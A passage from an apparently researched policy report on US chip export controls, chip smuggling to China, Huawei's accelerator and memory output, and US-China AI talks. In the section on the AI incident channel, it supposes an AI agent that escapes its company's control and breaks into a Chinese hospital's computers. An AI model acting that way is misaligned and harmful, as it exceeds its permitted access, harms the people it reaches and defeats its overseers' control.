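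This is strong evidence that somebody started these models on Blackwell chips. The one alternative DePue found is an AMD chip, the MI300X, with about half its processing units switched off. He ruled that out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the other five. He says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the result, though he doesn't name them. But by mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*.

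The evidence for smuggling is much weaker. A developer could start a model on one chip and train it on another, though there would be little reason to. More importantly, DePue's report acknowledges that the numbers "do not establish where the chips were located", as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, Chinese companies could apparently still legally rent Blackwells abroad when the study came out.

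The claims about where the chips are come from officials and anonymous sources. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quotes a senior US official who believed that DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably in Inner Mongolia, but wouldn't say how the government knew. Accounts differ for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to The Information's sources, Moonshot had linked eight-chip Blackwell servers in two Chinese firms' data centres. White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining GB300 servers and using more of them in Thailand. Eight-chip servers normally contain B200s or B300s, while Kimi K3's numbers match a GB200 or GB300, so the study fits Kratsios's account better. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot used several clusters.

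The latest models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun showed only traces of Hopper chips. These companies may still have used restricted chips, because the test can't distinguish an H800, which was once legal to sell to China, from an H100, which wasn't.

DePue also estimated that the five largest final training runs would have taken about 12,000 Blackwells, including 4,500 for Kimi K3, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). The Vanguard notes that the researchers aren't confident in these counts, which depend on guesses about training time and efficiency. Twelve thousand Blackwells have about as much computing power as 27,000 H100s, or 4% of Epoch's estimate of smuggled compute. If enforcement had stopped 90% of the smuggling, the remaining 10% would have been enough for all five runs at once. Experiments and serving customers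 take far more chips, so enforcement on that scale would hurt Chinese companies a lot without necessarily stopping them from training their best models.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) said the remote-access rule of 19 November was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. An exporter now has to ask several questions before it sends advanced chips to a data centre abroad:

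- Will the data centre give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total? Separate sites count as one if they share work as a single pool.
- Who are those customers? A company counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters in China or its ultimate parent does. The same test applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo.
- Is a customer from elsewhere training models for a Chinese company? If so, its use counts too.

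If the total is above the limit, the exporter needs a licence, which BIS will consider case by case. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers, and that if the data centre won't cooperate, BIS will presume the exporter knew about the restricted use. The rule also covers chips already abroad, so an operator that later decides to rent them to Chinese customers above the limit needs permission first.

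The limit of 12 million TPP is low. About 760 H100s reach it, or 330 B200s, or 86 Rubins. The hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model described earlier would take about seven and a half months to train on 760 H100s, and frontier models need far more computing power. ByteDance's reported 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia are more than 100 times the limit. Unless BIS raises the limit, it will take fewer chips to reach it with each new generation.

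BIS also introduced a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those countries. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. An American cloud company can therefore still build in Malaysia without this licence, but it needs the other licence to rent more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese customers. Holland & Knight lists the United Arab Emirates as a sixth country with a new requirement, subject to an exception for approved parties.

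Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. This is a serious threat to operators that want to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so to those that already have all the chips they need.

An exception covers computing that a customer uses only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or posts people see. That use must be reported to BIS. The exception presumably protects ordinary online businesses, but a customer's promise to stay within it is as hard to check as any other promise about chip use.

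BIS formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time. But according to National Law Review, it kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which still applies to those chips after a foreign company builds them into a server.

BIS also made a claim about its older rules that may matter more than any of this for Chinese-controlled capacity abroad. Those rules required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says this phrase always covered chips that a Chinese company bought indirectly, or whose computing power it mainly used remotely. On that reading, some earlier deals that companies thought legal were violations, and BIS has told those involved to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions contestable. A court might well ask why BIS needed a new rule if the old one already covered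 so much.

### First effects and doubts about enforcement

Suppliers and lenders reacted before the deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they couldn't deliver servers already ordered. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. The Indian Express reports that Nvidia also set up a committee to oversee compliance with export controls. But Chinese customers may not have lost much computing power yet, since existing data centres can keep serving them until February.

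Some of that demand may move to smuggling. Epoch thinks the 2025 restrictions on the H20 increased the incentive to smuggle, and the Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of chips entered China in roughly the three months after them. Licensed H200 sales and unlicensed rental have now ended at almost the same time, so Chinese companies have a stronger reason to buy from smugglers than they had then.

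Washington also needs help from governments with different priorities. Malaysia began requiring permits to export or tranship advanced American chips in 2025, under American pressure, and has since made several seizures. Singapore prosecutes people who lie to suppliers, but according to Outlook India, it says it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Even in the United States, a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre and use it from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

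### Two readings of the leaks

Opponents of the controls can cite this evidence as proof that a ban can't work. A server worth $400,000 fits on a pallet, Chinese buyers will pay well above the list price for it, and a dozen countries can serve as transit points. When one route closes, smugglers use another. If hundreds of thousands of chips get through whatever the US government does, American companies lose sales without keeping those chips out of China.

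Supporters answer that nobody has seriously tried to enforce the controls. Rental on any scale was legal for four years, and Malaysia had no permit rule for most of that time. They can also point out that Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions, and that a few very large buyers are easier to watch than many small smugglers. However, investigators are also most likely to notice large schemes. The New York Times found many small sellers, so the undetected part of the trade may be much less concentrated.

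Export controls can still have an effect when some chips get through, because they raise the price. According to Epoch AI, smuggled servers may sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At double the price, a fixed budget buys half as many chips, which adds about three months to the lag in the earlier model. At one and a half times the price, it adds a little under two. The controls then work like a tax paid to smugglers. Companies could avoid it by renting computing power abroad, which is a good reason to expect the new rule to matter more than another round of indictments.

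The Chinese price of Blackwell servers would therefore be one of the best ways to tell which side is right. If enforcement works, the premium should rise after February 2027 and stay high while fewer chips get through. If smugglers can easily replace what the rule cuts off, the premium should fall back within months. A rise could also come from higher demand, so the trade statistics are important too. If expensive servers stop arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia but start arriving from somewhere new, that would suggest smugglers are replacing the lost supply. If they don't reappear elsewhere, that would suggest enforcement is working.

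DePue's test could show how long Chinese developers take to get Rubin chips, which would be useful even without knowing where the chips are. The test will probably become less reliable, because developers now know about it and can generate their starting numbers differently. Even before DePue published it, the US official who spoke to Reuters expected DeepSeek to remove signs that it had used American chips.

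None of these tests will mean much if BIS grants most of the licences that data centres request, or if nobody finds out what happened to Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Supporters of the controls could then keep saying, with some justification, that nobody had tried to enforce them.

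## Whether controls speed up China's own chip industry

Huang told Congress on 1 December that a protected home market could help Huawei expand abroad, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the company expected about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. But Huawei had more orders than it could fill, so whether the controls have helped it depends on how they affected its supply of processors and memory as well as its competition.

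### How many accelerators China makes

The most detailed estimates of Huawei's output come from Epoch AI, which also estimated Nvidia's:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Accelerators in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average computing power per chip in 2026 (H100 = 1) | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Total computing power in 2026, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

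Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is less than a sixth as powerful, so their total computing power is under 4% of that of Nvidia's chips. The high end of Epoch's range is 6%.

These figures don't support Huang's statement to Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips in a year. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator in 2025, contains two processors. Counting them separately raises the total to about 1.5 million, but that includes some chips from late 2024. American officials have underestimated Huawei's output. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch's estimate.

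Other Chinese companies add a little to the total. Cambricon, the best known of them, planned to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. But it needs the same memory as Huawei and the same factories at SMIC, China's leading foundry. Epoch assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute. If so, China will produce about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in 2026, or 5% of Nvidia's output.

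### Why the new Ascend is weaker than the old one

Huawei's accelerator for 2026, the Ascend 950, does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, half an H100's and about a third less than the 910C's. The 950 has hardware for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C lacks, but chip companies rarely replace their best product with one that has a lower TPP.

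The likely reason is manufacturing. TSMC reportedly made many of the processors in the 910C, which Huawei obtained through a front company, while the 950 depends mainly on SMIC. A speck of dust or a misprinted line can ruin a whole die (the piece of silicon that holds a processor), so large dies fail more often. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is

e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die.

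Epoch assumes, for illustration, that 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip work. At the same defect density, about 18% of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, and about 35% of the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. Two good 910C dies would then take 3.3 times as much silicon as two good 950 dies. Huawei seems to have given up a third of each chip's computing power to get over three times as many chips from each wafer (the disc of silicon on which a foundry prints dies).

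The 950PR, one version of the 950, has half the arithmetic speed of the H100 and H200. It can fetch 1.6 terabytes a second from memory, compared with the H100's 3.35. These specifications are hard to reconcile with Tom's Hardware's ranking of the 950PR between the H100 and the H200. With the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier comparison, the 950PR could produce about 23 tokens a second for one user, while an H200 could produce 69. The 950DT, a version due at the end of 2026 with faster memory, would produce 57, the same as Nvidia's old H20.

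Huawei is trying to make up for this with larger systems. IEEE ComSoc Techblog reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, conceded that a single Ascend chip couldn't match an Nvidia chip but called Huawei's clusters the most powerful in the world. Nvidia's fastest links join 72 chips, and Huawei plans to join 8,192. But Huawei can't give every pair of chips in a cluster that large a full-speed connection, so performance depends on how well the software puts related work on nearby chips. Epoch AI thinks this approach could narrow the gap, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell by how much.

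The gap between individual Chinese and American chips will probably widen. SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, because the controls keep it from buying the best lithography machines. Nvidia's B200 arrived in late 2024, and the first Huawei Ascend chip that should come close to it is due in late 2028.

### Memory is scarcer than processors

SMIC's low yields are expensive, but they probably aren't the main limit on Huawei's output. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of the size used in Huawei's Ascend 950. At a yield of 35%, about 50 of them work, enough for 25 accelerators with two dies each. At that rate, the roughly 1.1 million 950s that Epoch estimates for 2026 would need fewer than 4,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Phone chips use many of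 those wafers, but even if the yield were half as high, Huawei's accelerators would need only about 12% of the total.

SMIC also takes longer than TSMC to make chips. JP Morgan estimates that a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. New capacity at SMIC therefore takes most of a year to add to sales.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much scarcer. Epoch's estimate of the memory in Huawei's 2026 accelerators shows how far the company has gone to find substitutes:

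| Source of memory | Accelerator | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from a stockpile, or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

The 910Cs will provide over a third of Huawei's computing power in 2026. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the US restriction of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Huawei will then have to get its HBM from Chinese suppliers.

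The largest of these suppliers, Changxin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is doing very well, but mostly from memory other than HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own brand without naming the manufacturer. If this is right, Epoch's figure of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM may be too high. Without any of them, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 14% lower.

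If Huawei can use only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to make just under 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. This estimate may be too low, because it leaves out chips like the 950PR. If Huawei kept making 750,000 950PRs a year, that would add almost 400,000 H100 equivalents, but the total would still be less than 2% of Nvidia's output.

Epoch calculates that, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That would be between half and three quarters of what Nvidia made in 2026, though Nvidia will presumably be far ahead by 2030.

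### Controls on chips, machines and memory

A ban on finished accelerators increases demand for Huawei's chips because Chinese buyers turn to Huawei instead, while a ban on lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory makes those chips harder to produce. Critics and supporters often discuss "the controls" as one policy, although the two bans have opposite effects on Huawei.

When a company can't increase production, extra demand mainly raises its prices. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of Huawei's 950PR rose about 20% as orders came in. Huawei can invest the extra profit in new factories and better designs, which is how Huang's mechanism would work. But the investment helps only if Huawei can buy what it lacks, and it can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from ASML.

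Much of Huawei's growth before 2026 depended on gaps in the supply controls. In 2024 it used the front company Sophgo to buy roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei's record in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that a protected market had created a Chinese supply chain, because the company relied heavily on components that the United States had tried to deny it.

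The timing of a ban also matters a lot. Chinese companies built up most of their HBM stockpile in the last few months of 2024, when they could see a ban coming. A ban that took effect immediately would have left Huawei with far fewer accelerators in 2025 and 2026. Smuggling can't easily fill a gap of this size. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, for over $40 billion, it would still produce only 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

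However, controls on chipmaking machines raise demand for Chinese machines, just as controls on chips raise demand for Chinese chips. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* describes how Huawei launched a toolmaker, SiCarrier, and began to expand its own chip factories. Huang's argument applies to SiCarrier as much as to Huawei's accelerators, but the machines take longer to replace. Huawei already has a usable accelerator, while Epoch doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

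The machine controls also have gaps. SemiAnalysis notes that they don't cover all of Huawei's new factories. They also leave out most of the equipment for hybrid bonding, which joins two pieces of silicon face to face with thousands of tiny copper contacts. Huawei plans to use this technique, which it calls LogicFolding, to stack processors and so fit in more transistors without better lithography. Besi, a leading maker of these bonding machines, got 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter.

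Stacking is much harder for an accelerator than for a phone chip. At Epoch's assumed defect density, pairing two untested phone dies gives a working stack about half the time. With dies of 800 square millimetres, only about 1% of stacks would work. Manufacturers can test dies before joining them, but accelerators also produce far more heat. Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in phones in 2026, but not in an Ascend accelerator until 2030.

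This makes Ben Thompson's proposal to sell chips but restrict chipmaking machines more coherent than it may look, because it would reduce both the demand for Huawei's accelerators and their supply. But China would have much more computing power in the meantime. Banning accelerators while letting SMIC and CXMT buy whatever machines they wanted would come closest to producing the result Huang predicts.

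### A goal older than the controls

China's government wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. In 2014 it set up a 139 billion yuan (approximate) national investment fund for the industry. The next year it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that called for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. CXMT and Cambricon were founded in 2016, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018.

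Earlier American restrictions influenced this policy too, so the years before 2022 don't show what China would have done without them. In 2015 the US government stopped Intel from supplying chips for an upgrade to China's fastest supercomputer. A year later China unveiled a faster one, built with Chinese processors. Chinese engineers had been working on those processors for years, so this isn't a clear example of Huang's argument. The government launched its second chip fund, of 204 billion yuan, in October 2019, five months after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List.

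A third fund, of 344 billion yuan, followed in May 2024. The second fund was 47% larger than the first, and another 47% increase would have made the third about 300 billion yuan. On this crude measure, the 2022 controls might account for the other 44 billion yuan, or roughly $6 billion. Three funds are too few to establish a trend, and Beijing also supports chipmakers through local governments, tax breaks and state banks. But the comparison is a reason not to attribute the whole programme to the controls.

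China's spending on chipmaking equipment rose more sharply, from about $28 billion in 2022 to almost $50 billion in 2024, according to SEMI, the industry's trade association. Part of this was stockpiling ahead of tighter rules, and much of the equipment makes older kinds of chip for cars and appliances.

Beijing had plenty of money but couldn't get Chinese companies to buy Chinese accelerators, either before the controls or in the first two years after them. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) gives Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, as $7.1 billion in 2021 and $17.1 billion in 2024. China's share of Nvidia's total revenue halved only because sales elsewhere grew faster. Chinese companies bought Nvidia's chips as long as it could offer a legal one, such as the H800 or H20.

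### Orders and software for domestic chips

Chinese companies bought more domestic chips in 2025 and 2026, after Washington stopped H20 sales and Beijing began to discourage them. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all ordered Ascends. Bernstein analysts estimated that Nvidia had 66% of China's AI chip market in 2024 and expected its share to fall to about 8% in the coming years. By August 2026 other analysts thought Chinese companies would supply 90% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Such figures generally exclude smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they overstate how much Chinese AI depends on Chinese hardware.

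Beijing has also promoted Chinese chips. MForum.ru's *Huawei ожидает, что выручка от ИИ-чипов в 2026 году вырастет* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, lists direct subsidies, refunds of up to half the electricity costs of data centres that use Chinese chips, and instructions to state companies to favour Huawei. The refunds matter because Huawei's Ascend systems use a lot of power. The effect of these measures is hard to separate from that of the American bans, since both make Huawei more attractive at the same time.

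The best evidence for Huang's view is in software. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, called CANN, dates from 2018 but had a poor reputation. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. By April 2026, however, Huawei's engineers had reportedly worked with DeepSeek before the release of V4, and Huawei's systems could run the model on the day it came out. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD.

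Huang had told Patel that same month that a similar outcome would be horrible for the United States. But V4's weights are in standard formats, and CAISI ran the model on Nvidia's chips without trouble. Will DePue's test also suggests that at least one version was first developed on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. So far DeepSeek has used Huawei's chips mainly to run its models and Nvidia's to train them.

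Epoch AI thinks CANN could improve quickly. Chinese developers have to get the most out of scarce chips, so they will find CANN's faults and tell Huawei, which can fix them and design its next chip accordingly. Nvidia's software improved in much the same way. Huawei has also published many parts of CANN as open source, and its Ascend 950 chip has hardware that supports CUDA's style of programming. Export controls have very probably sped up this work, because few developers would have put up with Ascend chips if they could have bought all the H100s they wanted. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them, and CANN remains years behind CUDA.

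### The H200 sales as a test

If export bans help Huawei, as Huang predicted, renewed sales should hold it back. Some American officials seem to have hoped that allowing H200 sales would do this, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. But Beijing let in too few of the chips to properly test the prediction.

Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports that Nvidia told Chinese customers in December 2025 that it hoped to start delivering H200 chips by mid-February. It expected to fill the first orders with 40,000 to 80,000 chips from existing stock. Chinese officials were considering whether to make buyers take a fixed ratio of domestic chips with each purchase. According to Observer's *Jensen Huang Wins Big* (2025), buyers would also have to explain why Chinese suppliers couldn't meet their needs.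 By May 2026 Nvidia hadn't delivered any H200s. Washington insisted that the chips stay inside China, while Beijing had told companies to use Nvidia's hardware mainly abroad.

In July, Kessler still called the exports "minimal". That month Beijing reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but it wanted them to run their models on Chinese chips. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* says several large internet companies then received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong.

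On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Huang returned six days later and could reverse her decision. On 3 December it was still unclear whether he would. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reported that day only that Nvidia "recently appeared to reconsider those sales".

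These numbers are hard to reconcile. At $20,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 120,000 H200s, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the total may include other Hopper products. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $12 billion at the same price. Either Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of them as sales, or the 600,000 figure, which comes from two anonymous sources, is too high.

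If it is right, Beijing was turning away a lot of computing power. The chips in Hong Kong would equal about two thirds of Huawei's entire 2026 output. They also contain over three times as much HBM as Epoch estimates Huawei will get from Chinese producers that year.

Chinese companies clearly wanted Nvidia's chips. CNA reports that by the end of October, sellers in China were asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. In the same month, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500. The order was worth over $35 billion at list price, almost three times the revenue Huawei expected from AI chips in 2026.

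Huang was therefore right that Chinese companies are reluctant to leave Nvidia. But his argument for selling assumes that their preferences decide what China buys. In 2026 Beijing overruled them, and the United States can't make China dependent on chips that Beijing keeps out. Jacob Feldgoise, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said China had largely refused to accept the H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

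### Whether earlier bans caused Beijing's refusal

Huang could reply that Beijing refused only because Washington had spent years proving itself an unreliable supplier. The timing partly supports this. Beijing tolerated Nvidia's growing sales until 2024. It turned against the H20 in the summer of 2025, after Washington had banned the chip and then allowed it again. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had particularly offended Chinese leaders. Without the controls of 2022 and 2023, Alibaba might still be buying whatever Nvidia offered.

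Fear of being cut off doesn't fully explain Beijing's limits on foreign chips. A country that expects an embargo usually imports as much as it can beforehand, as Chinese companies did with HBM in 2024. An H200 already in Shanghai will keep working whatever Washington does next, unless it has a back door of the kind China's internet regulator said it suspected in the H20. Leaving 600,000 chips in Hong Kong makes more sense if Beijing wants to keep customers and programmers for Huawei. That aim also fits the policy Beijing had followed since 2014, and its decision to reserve the work of running models for Chinese chips while making exceptions for training, where Huawei is weakest.

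Beijing may also have used the chips as leverage in its trade talks with Washington. It may have had all of these motives at once, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much each one mattered. But a fear of embargoes would be hard to undo. Washington could promise a steady supply, but no president can bind the next one, and Congress was trying to ban Blackwell sales by law. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* reports that analysts expect China to keep investing heavily in its own chips.

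The episode also can't show whether large, steady sales would slow Huawei down. Huawei was selling everything it could make, so even if Beijing had admitted all 600,000 H200s, Huawei might have lost some pricing power but few orders. This weakens Huang's argument for the next couple of years. The argument would become stronger if Chinese memory production caught up, because Huawei would then need customers for its extra chips, and Nvidia could win those customers instead. The RTX Pro orders would be a better test than the H200s if Beijing lets the cards in, because they are large enough to affect how many Ascends the same companies buy.

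### Huawei outside China

The comparison with 5G depends on Huawei selling AI chips abroad, and there is little sign that it has sold many. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project with 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but withdrew the statement a day later. That summer Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering small batches to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but hadn't closed any deals. Even the Malaysian order would have provided only as much computing power as about 2,300 Nvidia H100s, if the chips had been Ascend 910Cs.

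American pressure may explain some of this. Shortly before the Malaysian announcement, BIS had warned that companies using Ascends anywhere in the world might break US export law, which would worry any buyer who also needs American technology. A foreign customer would also get a slower chip with less familiar software. A lower price partly makes up for this. Epoch guesses that the 950DT costs about $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, but the B300 offers over three times as much arithmetic per dollar.

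But Huawei's main problem abroad is that it has few AI chips to sell. When it came to dominate the market for mobile networks, it could order as many chips as it needed from foreign foundries. If it exported half of its accelerators in 2026, it would supply the rest of the world with about 440,000 H100 equivalents, 2% of Nvidia's output, and leave Chinese companies even shorter of chips. Beijing is unlikely to want that while Alibaba and Tencent are waiting for chips.

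The 5G comparison could become more realistic around 2030, if CXMT meets its targets and Huawei can make at least ten times as much computing power as it does now. Until then, American restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory do more than any other US policy to keep Huawei out of foreign markets. Selling H200s to China would do much less, and if CXMT can keep buying American equipment, Huawei will have chips to export sooner.

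## Whether controls obstruct cooperation on AI safety

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS released its rule on remote access to chips. This suggests that chip restrictions don't completely prevent cooperation on AI safety, although the meeting could still have achieved more without them.

### Chip measures and talks since 2023

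| Date | Chip measures and retaliation | Diplomacy on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | BIS widens its chip controls | Both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks; Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI |
| May 2024 | Washington revokes Intel's and Qualcomm's licences to supply Huawei | Officials meet in Geneva |
| November 2024 | No major measure | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
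| December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory; China bans exports of three minerals to the US | No formal talks |
| 2025 | Washington restricts the H20, then allows it; a new rule on Chinese subsidiaries and China's rare-earth controls end in a truce | No formal talks |
| May 2026 | BIS is licensing H200 sales | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing |
| September 2026 | No major measure | Trade negotiators discuss AI in New York; Trump and Xi meet in Washington |
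| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access; Nvidia halts its licensed sales | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

The Geneva talks were the first between the two governments to deal only with AI. Both sides used them partly to complain, the Americans about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions on their AI industry. There was no second round before Biden left office. The controls may be one reason, but the American election six months after the talks is another.

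Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. Just over two weeks later, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day. *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the ban as retaliation for wider chip curbs. Neither government withdrew the nuclear statement.

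According to Sheehan, the US and China agreed to set up a new government dialogue after the Beijing summit of May 2026. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the Beijing and Washington meetings together led to agreements to communicate better about AI risks, set up trade and investment bodies, and extend a trade truce.

In late 2023, AI diplomacy made progress within weeks of a major tightening of the controls. The gap in talks in 2025 coincided with a tariff war as well as new chip rules. This suggests that talks depend more on the general state of relations than on the latest chip rule, though there have been too few talks to be confident.

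### Whether the AI dialogue has met

The new dialogue has met at least once, as part of trade talks in New York on 20 September led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, at the end. Four days after the talks, China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

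The ministry was evidently not counting Geneva, and not everyone counts New York either. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* describes the round expected in November as the first. An American official could therefore say that the dialogue hadn't started while a Chinese official said it was under way, and both could defend the claim.

The main results came at the Washington summit a few days later. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the dialogue would meet by November. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) According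 to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, both governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The incident channel is the most practical of these agreements, but neither government has explained how it would work. On 10 November, Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

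The threshold for sending an alert matters a lot. Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent for an afternoon and the agent gets into a Chinese hospital's computers. The company might consider this a minor fault, already fixed, while Chinese officials might suspect an attack. A channel would be useful in that case, but only if the American side knew about the intrusion and thought it serious enough to report.

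Secretary of State Marco Rubio's comments the same day suggested less progress than Bessent's. Rubio said officials had talked "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the US-China AI dialogue. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步該谈什么* (2026) still described the round as expected in November, and proposed that it cover what developers must do before they release a system. By early December, neither government seems to have announced whether the round took place. If Beijing postponed it because of the chip rule, that would be the strongest evidence in the record that controls obstruct cooperation on AI safety.

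### The understanding on military AI

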